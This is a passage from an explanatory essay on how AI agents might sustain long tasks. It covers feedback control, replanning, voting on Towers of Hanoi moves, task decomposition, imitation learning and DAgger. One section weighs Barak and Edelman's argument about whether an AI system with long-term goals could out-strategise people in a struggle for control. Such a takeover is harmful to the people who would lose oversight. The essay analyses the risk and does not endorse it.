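Correction keeps the deviation bounded if it brings $a-k$ between −1 and 1. If the variance is $V$ at one step, it is $(a-k)^2V + \sigma^2$ at the next. It stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

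$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-(a-k)^2}.$$

For $a=1.1$ and $k=0.6$, the typical deviation settles at about $1.15\sigma$, whether the task has 100 steps or a million. The correction doesn't have to be precise, since the typical deviation is still only $2.3\sigma$ at $k=0.2$. But above $k=2.1$, each correction overshoots so far that the swings grow. A delay before the correction takes effect narrows the safe range of $k$. While observations are missing, the deviation grows as if $k$ were zero.

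The faulty compass in the ship example adds a constant push $c$ on every leg, which leaves a lasting average deviation of $c/(1-a+k)$. When $a=k=1$, this deviation is $c$, so the ship that re-aimed at every fix still missed by one leg's drift.

Partial correction can work better than full correction because measurements contain errors too. Suppose $a=1$ and each measurement has an independent error with the same variance, $\sigma^2$, as the noise in a step. Correcting the whole measured deviation gives a variance of $2\sigma^2$, while correcting about 62% of it gives the minimum, $1.62\sigma^2$. A crew with a poor satellite receiver would therefore do better to correct only part of each apparent drift.

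In the check-and-redo model, longer tasks still fail more often, whereas in this model the typical deviation stops growing. This is because a faulty step that passes its check stays in the work permanently, while here the agent can still observe and correct a deviation that it missed earlier. Miranda's two-state model also gives an agent that is off track a new chance to return at every step.

A bounded deviation can still make a task fail if the agent must never cross a certain limit. Suppose $k=a$, the noise is normally distributed and the task fails if the deviation ever exceeds $4\sigma$. The chance of failure at any one step is about one in 16,000. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of failing at least once is 47%.

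*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to study conversations in which a language model gradually moves away from its instructions. It measures drift by comparing a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, used as a reference. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, drift levelled off, and reminding the models of the goal usually lowered it. For the smallest Llama model, the estimated level at which drift settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders.

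This is only modest evidence that drift stays bounded on long tasks, because the controlled task's conversations lasted eight turns and the models are old. Dongre and colleagues also estimated the resting level from the tendency of drift to fall after high readings, but random measurement error alone would produce some of that tendency. Even if drift is stable, its level may be too high for the task.

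### Planning ahead and acting briefly

Correcting a fixed share of the current deviation requires no view of the future. Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, adds a plan. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s. A shop that orders stock every week could apply it as follows:

1. On Monday, the shop counts its stock.
2. It forecasts demand for the next eight weeks and finds the eight weekly orders that minimise the expected cost of storage and shortages, within the limits of its warehouse and its supplier.
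3. It places only the first order.
4. The next Monday it counts again and makes a new eight-week plan, which reaches one week further than the last.

The seven orders the shop never places still affect the first one. If a holiday rush in week six will need more goods than the supplier can deliver in a week, the plan shows that the shop has to start building up stock early. Each plan is open-loop, but placing the first order and then planning again makes the control closed-loop. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) describes the method this way.

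Replanning has limits even when the observations are perfect. An eight-week plan doesn't account for a rush in week nine, and a planning window that is too short can lead an agent into a position with no good options. Looking ahead is also sometimes unnecessary. *Automatic Generation of High-Speed Solvers* (Mattingley, Wang and Boyd, 2011) notes that on some problems a skilled designer can get similar performance by tuning a conventional controller.

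### When planning on the best guess is enough

In one class of problems, the shop loses nothing by planning as though its forecast were certain. The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved this result, called certainty equivalence, in the 1950s. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) showed that, under some conditions, the best first action is the same as if every unknown quantity were sure to equal its mean.

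A one-step case shows why. An agent at deviation $x$ chooses an adjustment $u$, a random disturbance $w$ follows, and the agent pays the square of the final deviation. Its expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x+u+w)^2\right] = (x+u+\bar{w})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(w),$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the mean of $w$. The variance adds to the cost, but no choice of $u$ can change it. The agent should therefore choose $u=-(x+\bar{w})$, just as it would if $w$ were certain to equal $\bar{w}$.

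Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, give the conditions under which certainty equivalence holds over many periods. The payoff must be quadratic, the system must respond linearly to actions, the shocks must be Gaussian, and the agent must know the model apart from the shocks. The agent can then solve the planning problem as if it knew the future and replace each unknown future value with its best forecast. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically on a system with $a=0.9$ and equal penalties on deviation and correction. The best correction is about $k=0.52$ whether the noise is zero or large, while the expected loss rises with the variance of the noise.

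In a special case, receding-horizon control is optimal, provided that each plan covers the whole remaining task and the agent replans after taking the first action. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) proves this for economic policy, where the best action at each date is the first step of a plan recalculated with the latest information. The agent needs good average forecasts, but not a separate plan for every possible surprise.

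A quadratic cost assigns the same penalty to a 1 km miss on either side, which is wrong if there is a reef on the left. The crew should then aim to the right of the course it would choose in calm water, and further right in rougher seas, because planning on the average would put the ship too close to the reef.

Small errors in the model are less serious. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies controllers that estimate an unknown linear system and then act as if the estimate were exact. It proves that the gap between their performance and the optimum scales with the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts the gap to about a quarter.

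Uncertainty about the effect of the agent's own actions changes the answer more. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a review of research on monetary policy, traces this point to the economist William Brainard in 1967. Suppose an action $u$ moves the deviation by $bu$, and the agent knows only that $b$ has mean $\bar{b}$ and variance $s^2$. The expected cost is then $(x+\bar{b}u)^2 + s^2u^2$, and the best action is

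$$u = -\frac{\bar{b}\,x}{\bar{b}^2+s^2}.$$

Larger actions now add uncertainty, so the agent should correct only part of the deviation. With $\bar{b}=1$, it should correct 80% of the deviation if $s=0.5$ and 50% if $s=1$.

### Acting in order to learn

A cautious agent that is unsure what its actions do takes smaller ones, so it learns less from them and may become even more uncertain, especially if the system is changing. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a lecture from the Technical University of Denmark, gives it as a reason not to use cautious controllers on systems that vary over time.

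The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum addressed this problem around 1960 with what he called dual control. An action affects both the system and what the agent will know later, so the agent should choose it with both effects in mind. A driver in an unfamiliar car might brake gently on an empty road to find out how the brakes respond. This slows the trip a little but makes the rest of it safer.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, worked through examples with two decisions each. The aim is to keep a quantity near zero while an outside force raises it. In one, the agent's uncertainty about the effect of its control is centred on zero, so it doesn't know whether pushing will raise or lower the quantity. A controller that plans on the average assumes that pushing has no effect, so it does nothing, learns nothing and has an expected cost of 24.1. Brainard-style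 caution also leads it to do nothing. The best policy is to push by 1.67, observe the direction of the response and use that knowledge for the second decision, which reduces the expected cost to 17.6.

Deliberate experiments were less necessary in the other six examples. In five of them, the best first action was smaller than the action based on averages, because the benefit of caution outweighed the benefit of probing. Bar-Shalom and Tse point out that ordinary actions also reveal something about the system, so an agent often learns without planning to. In practice, an agent that replans with its latest estimates may do nearly as well as one that plans its learning.

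*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that exact dual control is practically unsolvable in most cases, because the agent would have to consider everything it might observe and how it would respond. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an exact solution for one special class of systems. Its controller adds random variation to its actions when it still has too little information about the system.

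Dual control complicates the claim that doing long tasks well is largely a matter of doing short tasks well repeatedly. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's example, an exploratory push raises the expected cost of the first period from about 6.2 to 7.2 but lowers the expected cost of the second from 17.9 to 10.4. An agent that judged each step only by its immediate result would never make the push. Carlsmith's system, which optimizes only for a person's reward for its next proposal, would suggest such an experiment only if it expected the person to see its value.

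## Whether long tasks divide into short steps that can be checked

Checking and redoing steps helps only if a task has steps that can be checked. The second premise of the reply to the sceptics is an assumption that long tasks divide into steps with observable results. A step is checkable here if someone can judge its result soon, with little effort or expense, and without knowing how the whole task ends.

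Unlike adding up a column of figures, choosing a site for a factory is hard to check, even if it takes only an afternoon, because a good site and a bad one can look alike until the factory has run for years. A crash test gives quick results, but a manufacturer can't afford to crash every car it makes. Whether a step can be checked also depends on who checks it. A beginner who sees a chess player give up a queen can't tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder, but a chess program can usually evaluate it within seconds.

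### A million moves without an error

The strongest evidence for dividing a task finely comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models in mid-2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as researchers added more. Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a 20-disk solution with no wrong moves, produced with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no long reasoning before it answers.

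Their system makes each move as follows:

1. A fresh call to the model receives the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. It returns one move and the position that results.
2. A program discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted.
3. The system collects more answers in the same way until one of them has $k$ more votes than any other. The winning answer supplies the position for the next move.

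The program discards badly formatted answers instead of repairing them because bad formatting is often a sign of confused reasoning. Long answers are often a sign of it too. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one very long answer, the model failed to apply the rule that only the top disk on a peg can move, found three moves where the procedure guarantees only one, and repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

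A small lead in votes is surprisingly powerful. Suppose that only two answers compete and that each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the right answer wins with $j+k$ votes to $j$, that sequence of votes has probability $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels $j$, so the ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences. The odds of a wrong result are therefore

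$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k,$$

and the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = \left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right]^{-s}.$$

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle for a model that is 99% accurate on each move.

| Lead required, $k$ | Average votes per move | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution |
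|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

One extra vote per move raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. A 30-disk puzzle has about a thousand times as many moves, but a lead of six votes would keep the chance above 99%. GPT-4.1 mini made about one error in 1,000 moves, so the three-vote lead that Meyerson and colleagues used gave it a calculated 99.9% chance of success.

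Voting works best on very small steps because two long answers rarely agree at every point. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if each call to a 99% accurate model produced 100 moves instead of one, the expected cost would be about 2.7 times as high for the same $k$. With 1,000 moves per call, it would be about 23,000 times as high.

All these figures assume independent votes. In a trial that ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But over the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the researchers included very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some answers the model read one list backwards, so it tried to put disk 13 on disk 14 when disk 2 was on top. The correct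 move still won, probably partly because the model wrote the resulting position in two different ways in the wrong answers, which split their votes.

Requiring a larger lead makes the vote less likely to choose the right answer if a wrong answer is more common. If the model found the right move only 40% of the time at some step, a vote requiring a lead of three would select it 23% of the time, and one requiring a lead of four only 16%. One such step in a million-step task would make most attempts fail.

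### What made the puzzle easy to divide

The prompt gave the model a complete strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. This procedure solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, and it allows exactly one right answer for each move. The model could work out each move from a few lines of text, and nothing disturbed the disks between moves.

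The known strategy matters because legal moves alone don't guarantee the right result. If the smallest disk always went anticlockwise instead, all 1,048,575 moves would be legal and a program that checked them against the rules would accept them, but the stack would end up on the wrong peg.

The system relied on agreement between answers and did not check its moves against the rules or the goal. Agreement is a good sign of correctness when correct answers are identical and errors are scattered. But a company that asks ten good advisers for a strategy may get ten different answers, several of them sound. It could group equivalent answers, but a majority for one strategy would be much weaker evidence than a majority for one legal move.

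Meyerson and colleagues chose these conditions deliberately, to test execution separately from what they call insight. In a smaller experiment, they had agents divide the problem as well, by repeatedly splitting a multiplication into simpler problems and voting on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time. This is a step towards dividing tasks automatically, although multiplication also has definite answers and a method that children learn at school. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or have no division that a computer could feasibly find.

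### Strategy made in small steps

People often manage long projects without a procedure or a single right answer at each step. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought good policymaking usually works this way. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) describes two ways an official might deal with inflation. One is to rank every value that matters, list every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all public controls, and work out which serves those values best. The other is to aim mainly at keeping prices level, compare a few options and expect to return to the problem soon. Lindblom called the second method "successive limited comparisons", or muddling through.

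Lindblom's case for small steps is close to the case for replanning. Policymakers learn from earlier steps what similar ones are likely to do. A small step does not require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, and its results test the predictions behind it. If it is a mistake, policymakers can often correct it quickly. Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), a blog post on US defence spending, applies this reasoning to new weapons. It criticises officials for controlling programmes by their predicted lifetime cost, which requires forecasts of technology, threats and even the economy. It argues that they should decide in increments instead.

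Lindblom also expected policymakers to change their goals as they go along. That makes muddling through more flexible than pursuing a fixed goal, but it also makes the steps harder to check. If the goal has changed by the time the results come in, a disappointing result may mean that the policy failed or only that people now want something else.

In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) separates Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning from the argument for small steps, and finds that the criticism has held up well. The criticism can be right even where the argument for small steps fails, because a problem may be too complex to plan in full and still too tightly connected to solve piece by piece.

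The management scholar Henry Mintzberg took a similar view of strategy in organisations. His paper *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) defines strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions" instead of a plan made in advance. This definition includes emergent strategies, which form as decisions accumulate, even if nobody intended the overall pattern. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) places real strategies on a continuum between deliberate and emergent. In an "umbrella strategy", for example, leaders set broad limits and others decide what to do within them.

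Emergent strategies are good evidence that an organisation can make progress over many years without a detailed long-range plan, but weaker evidence that its steps could be checked. If people can recognise the strategy only in hindsight, they could not have checked each decision against it at the time. The pattern that emerges can also be a bad one, as in the American government's conduct of the Vietnam War, which Mintzberg studied alongside Volkswagen.

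### Commitments that pay off only at the end

Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, objects that some policies are indivisible and so cannot proceed by small adjustments. The example is crewed space exploration. A government can't buy half a Moon landing with half the budget, so it has to make a large commitment before it gets the landing.

A task whose payoff cannot be divided can still have steps that can be checked. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968 and rehearsed everything except the landing with Apollo 10 the following May, two months before Apollo 11 landed. These flights tested whether the equipment and procedures worked, but could not show whether the landing would be worth its cost.

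Bridges are similar in that a half-built one carries no traffic. But engineers have a reliable theory for predicting how a bridge will behave for decades from what they can measure now, such as the strength of the steel, so they can reject a bad design before construction starts.

A queen sacrifice in chess looks bad by the usual count of pieces, sometimes for many moves. Chess programs can still judge it early because they search through possible replies. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, also used millions of finished games to estimate which positions tend to win.

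Managers building a chip factory can check every month whether construction is on time and within budget, but not whether customers will want the chips in ten years. They can divide the construction into checkable steps much more easily than the bet on demand. In some cases they can make the bet smaller by building in stages or signing up customers first, though this may let a competitor build a full-size plant sooner.

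### When good steps do not make a good whole

Even if every step has a clear result, the steps can affect one another. Suppose an online shop is considering two changes, and its monthly profit in thousands of pounds is

$$\Pi = 100 + ax + by + cxy,$$

where $x$ is 1 if it makes the first change and 0 if not, and $y$ does the same for the second. Testing each change alone reveals $a$ and $b$ but says nothing about the interaction $c$.

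One team tests a promise of next-day delivery, which raises profit by 10. Another tests sending out orders only every other day, which saves 8 in transport costs. Both changes pass their tests, but a shop that makes both will keep breaking its delivery promise. If refunds and lost customers make $c=-48$, its profit falls to 70.

Closed-loop execution can handle this case. If the shop introduces the promise first and then tests the new dispatch schedule with the promise in place, it will see profit drop from 110 to 70 and cancel the schedule. Each team went wrong by testing its change against the old shop, which the other team was about to alter.

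Changes that work only together are harder to deal with. Suppose the shop could open small local warehouses and promise same-day delivery. The warehouses alone would cost 20 more than they bring in, and the promise alone would lose 10 in refunds. Together they would attract enough customers to make $c=70$, for a profit of 140. An agent that tries one change at a time and keeps only those that raise profit will reject both and stay at 100. More frequent or more accurate checks won't help, because every check is already correct. To find the better plan, the agent has to introduce both changes at once, or understand why they belong together and accept a temporary loss after the first.

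With two possible changes, the shop could try all four combinations. With 20 changes, there are 190 pairs and 1,048,576 combinations, about as many as the moves in the 20-disk puzzle. Most interactions among the changes may be negligible in practice, but single-step tests do not show which ones matter.

### Barak and Edelman's argument about long-term planning

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), computer scientists Barak and Edelman base an argument about AI risk on whether people can judge work when they receive it. They count writing software, designing a bridge and producing a scientific paper as short-term goals, because others can evaluate the product on its own merits. They say leading a company or a country involves long-term goals, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence before trying it.

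Barak and Edelman accept that AI may become far better than people at many kinds of work. But they argue that in a struggle for control, an AI system with long-term goals would face people who have their own powerful short-term AI systems, so it would need a decisive advantage in long-term strategy. They doubt that greater intelligence provides one. Their reason is the sceptics' argument from chaos, which holds that far enough ahead, as with the weather, the most sophisticated model forecasts no better than a simple rule.

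Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use AI. An AI adviser proposes individual decisions and explains how each would improve something measurable, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy whose steps do not each make measurable progress and whose merits cannot be explained briefly. The strategy is like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies could justify, so the company's board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world.

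This supports the argument for replanning more than the sceptics' case. If strategies that can't be divided into measurable steps are rarely worth much, a system that is good only at measurable steps loses little without them. It could run a company by repeatedly making the kind of decision the adviser makes. People would then need access to equally good short-term systems for protection, and those systems would protect them only to the extent that they are trustworthy.

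The comparison with weather also ignores that firms accumulate money, technology and customers, whereas a warm week has almost no effect on the weather a year later. If two firms start equal and one grows 1% a month relative to the other, it will be 3.3 times as large after ten years, even if neither can forecast the tenth year. Barak and Edelman could answer that the slower firm would buy the same AI tools and close the gap. The outcome would then depend on how quickly it could catch up, not on anyone's ability to forecast ten years ahead.

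Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They take this as a sign that long-term leadership depends less on cognitive skill. This is weak evidence, because companies choose leaders for many qualities, which lowers the average score even if intelligence helps at every level. In the same data, chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only about 0.4 above average, so scores rose with company size. Differences between people are also a poor guide to what a system far outside the human range could do.

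A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay questions whether science and engineering are short-term work. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was not obvious that his approach would succeed until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Mathematicians could check the finished proof line by line, but years earlier they had no comparable way to check whether Hamilton's approach was worth pursuing.

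Barak and Edelman's remaining point is that if a system is rewarded only at the end of a task and can reach a dead end at any step, the share of training attempts that earn a reward shrinks exponentially with the task's length, as in LeCun's formula. They wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but developers have since used it to train thinking models that are much better at long calculations. Those calculations, however, have answers that a program can check. If a task divides into checkable steps, developers can also reward progress along the way. Without such steps, the system gets little feedback for learning during training or for correcting its mistakes afterwards.

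## Learning to act after one's own mistakes: covariate shift and on-policy data

An agent can observe the result of every step and still drift off course. Suppose a novice helmsman learns by watching an expert who never strays more than a few metres from the route. The novice can always see the ship's position, so the steering is closed-loop. But when a gust pushes the ship 500 metres off the route, the novice doesn't know how to bring it back, because the expert never had to make such a large correction.

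This problem affects imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert. The simplest kind, behaviour cloning, uses a record of the situations an expert met and the action the expert took in each. It trains a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation, to predict the expert's action. The policy's actions then affect which situations it meets next. Most prediction programs have no such influence. For example, a program that mislabels one photograph gets the same next photograph as one that labels it correctly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a policy's influence on its future situations can make its errors compound. The mismatch between the situations a learner trained on and those its own actions lead it into is an example of covariate shift.

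### The van that had only seen good driving

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), an early self-driving system, shows how the mismatch arises. It steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that took in a 960-pixel camera image, passed it through five hidden units and produced a steering direction. A person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network learned to match the driver's steering to the image. It could then process 25 images a second, so it had plenty of observations.

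Pomerleau saw that the driver would keep the van in the middle of the road, so the training images would never show how to get back there. A longer drive would mostly have added more images taken from the middle of the road, so he used software to shift and rotate each camera image, making 14 more in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off. For each altered image, a simple steering model calculated the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. A variant in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* shifted the image seven times to each side, in steps of 25 cm. The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for as much as half a mile at a time.

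The method worked because Pomerleau could use geometry to work out both the missing situations and the right response to each. It did not help with changes he had not simulated. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove back the other way, the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from side to side. This was also covariate shift, but it was caused by a change in the surroundings rather than by the network's own errors.

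### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on how much damage a cloned policy's errors can do. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a second on the road and 1 for a second off it. Let $\epsilon$ be the average rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert, measured in the situations that the expert reaches. The bound then follows in four steps:

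1. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it is in situations the expert could also have reached, so its training applies.
2. The chance that it has disagreed at least once by any given step is no more than the sum of its error rates over the whole task, which is $T\epsilon$.
3. After the first disagreement it may be somewhere its training never covered. In the worst case, every later step costs 1. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most $T\epsilon$.
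4. There are $T$ steps, so the total extra cost is at most $T \times T\epsilon$.

Writing $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of the learned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for that of the expert, this gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10, and doubling the length of the task quadruples it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a version with a constant error rate, in which the first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and ruins the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. In the same example, the expected number of ruined steps is about 4.9. If each error ruined only the step on which it happened, the expected number would be 0.1. Almost all the damage therefore comes from what the policy does after its first error.

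LeCun's formula also assumes no recovery after the first error, but it measures the chance of a flawless run, which is about 90% here. The quadratic bound is a worst case for how much of the task goes wrong on average. Some problems reach it, but many do not. For example, the road looks nearly the same from a van that has drifted 10 cm from the centre, so even a crudely trained network may steer it back.

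### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

ALVINN's altered images covered small displacements on a road, but few tasks have such convenient geometry. A more general remedy is to let the learner make its own mistakes and ask the expert what to do about them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

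1. The expert performs the task several times, and the system records each situation and the expert's action in it.
2. The system trains a policy to predict those actions.
3. The policy performs the task itself, and the system records the situations it reaches.
4. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
5. The system adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 3.
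6. After a set number of rounds, the system keeps whichever policy does best in a validation test.

In steps 3 and 4, the policy stays in control while the expert only supplies answers. If the policy steers towards a ditch, the expert answers "turn left", but the van continues towards the ditch and the next question is about a position even closer to it. Data from situations that the learner itself reaches is called on-policy data. Optionally, the expert can take over some of the time in early rounds, when a poor policy might otherwise spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

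Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy received a shrunken image of the game and set the steering five times a second. When it trained only on a human expert's laps, adding more laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With a method from Ross and Bagnell's earlier paper, which mixes the policies from successive rounds at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

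In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each move. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the cloned policy's training data had no examples of being pressed against one. The cloned policy often got stuck in that position, even though it observed the obstacle five times a second. DAgger's later rounds included such positions and the planner's moves for escaping them, and its policies learned to get free.

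### How recoverability changes the bound

The improved bound depends on recoverability. Let $\mu$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert does everything afterwards. Now imagine that the learner performs the first part of a task and the expert performs the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses a single action. If the learner and the expert would choose the same action, nothing changes, and if they would choose differently, the extra cost is at most $\mu$. Moving the handover from the first step to the last takes $T$ such changes, so

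$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. DAgger can find a policy close to this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu T$, if some available policy does well on all the situations collected.

The table compares the two bounds for an error rate of 0.001.

| Steps, $T$ | Cloning, $T^2\epsilon$ | DAgger, $\mu=1$ | DAgger, $\mu=10$ | DAgger, $\mu=T$ |
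|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 300 | 90 | 0.3 | 3 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

For 100 steps, the bound is 10 for cloning and $0.1\mu$ for DAgger. If an expert could undo any mistake within a step or so, $\mu$ is about 1 and DAgger's bound is about a hundredth of cloning's. If a single error can ruin the rest of the task, $\mu$ equals $T$ and the bounds are the same. Mistakes in Super Tux Kart are easy to recover from because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

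This comparison slightly favours DAgger because it assumes the same error rate for both methods. A cloned policy has to be right 99.9% of the time only in the situations an expert meets, while a DAgger policy also has to be that accurate in the messier situations it reaches on its own, which may be harder to learn.

DAgger also gives every disagreement with the expert equal weight. A policy that drives off a cliff on its first move would disagree with the expert only once, because it has no choices left to make after that. It would therefore score better than a policy that drives safely but brakes a little late at every corner. Later methods address this by also estimating how much each wrong action would worsen long-term performance.

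### How much does the interaction help?

Asking an expert about thousands of awkward situations can be expensive, so it matters whether cloning needs the help. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the quadratic bound takes the learner's error rate as given, so it doesn't show how well a learner could do with a certain number of demonstrations. In the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight, cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

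Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how far even the best learner must fall short of the expert. For a task with $|S|$ possible situations and $N$ demonstrations, this shortfall is proportional to $|S|T^2/N$ in the worst case. Cloning already achieves this when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. A learner that can question the expert during $N$ attempts of its own can't do better, because some situations never come up in training, and in the worst case the learner fails for the rest of the task when it meets one. Errors in these worst-case tasks are not recoverable, so the result is consistent with DAgger's bound.

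With an exact model of how the environment responds to actions, an algorithm from the same paper reduces the worst-case dependence on task length from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$. Doubling the length of a task would then require about 2.8 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee, instead of four times.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make a stronger case for cloning. They study policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily when it gives less probability to the expert's action. Language models are usually trained with the same loss. They prove that, when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only in proportion to $T$, without any interaction. If the total reward is fixed however long the task lasts, the shortfall doesn't depend on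 $T$.

The basic idea is to count whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point in 5% of runs. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout 200 independent demonstrations is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.004%, whether each run has ten steps or 10,000. Enough demonstrations therefore rule out nearly every policy that departs often. A departure can spoil at most the whole run, so the bound on total loss is proportional to $T$. The quadratic bound is higher because it allows for errors spread thinly over many runs, which makes a longer run more likely to contain one.

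The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows rapidly with the length of the task, and the quadratic growth returns. The quadratic growth can also return if the expert sometimes acts at random. Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert can't improve the guarantee further, even in environments where mistakes are easy to correct. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, a cloned policy's performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task got longer.

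Practitioners have nevertheless often found that interaction helps, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge. One explanation is that real learners can't represent their experts. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to walk or run by copying an expert that could see the simulator's exact record of the robot's position and movement. The learners saw only the three most recent observations, which were not always enough to work out what the expert knew, so no amount of data could make them perfect copies.

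Song and colleagues varied task length from 50 to 450 steps and adjusted the scores for length. Cloned policies fell further behind the expert as the task got longer, while DAgger policies showed a weaker effect. Foster and colleagues had found little effect in similar tasks with learners that could represent their expert, so Song and colleagues suggest that a learner's inability to represent the expert may be the more basic cause of compounding. This evidence is not conclusive because it compares two separate studies, but it fits the theory, since the proof for cloning assumes that the learner can represent the expert.

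The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Interaction helps most when the learner copies the expert imperfectly but can recover from its mistakes, and it helps little when the learner could copy the expert exactly or cannot recover from its first mistake.

### Training language-model agents on their own mistakes

A small language model that learns from a larger one is probably an imperfect copy, so the theory suggests that it should benefit from on-policy data. Its input at each turn also contains the whole task history, including everything it has written, so its own words can move it away from its training data even before it changes a file. This may partly explain the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a record of errors leads to more errors.

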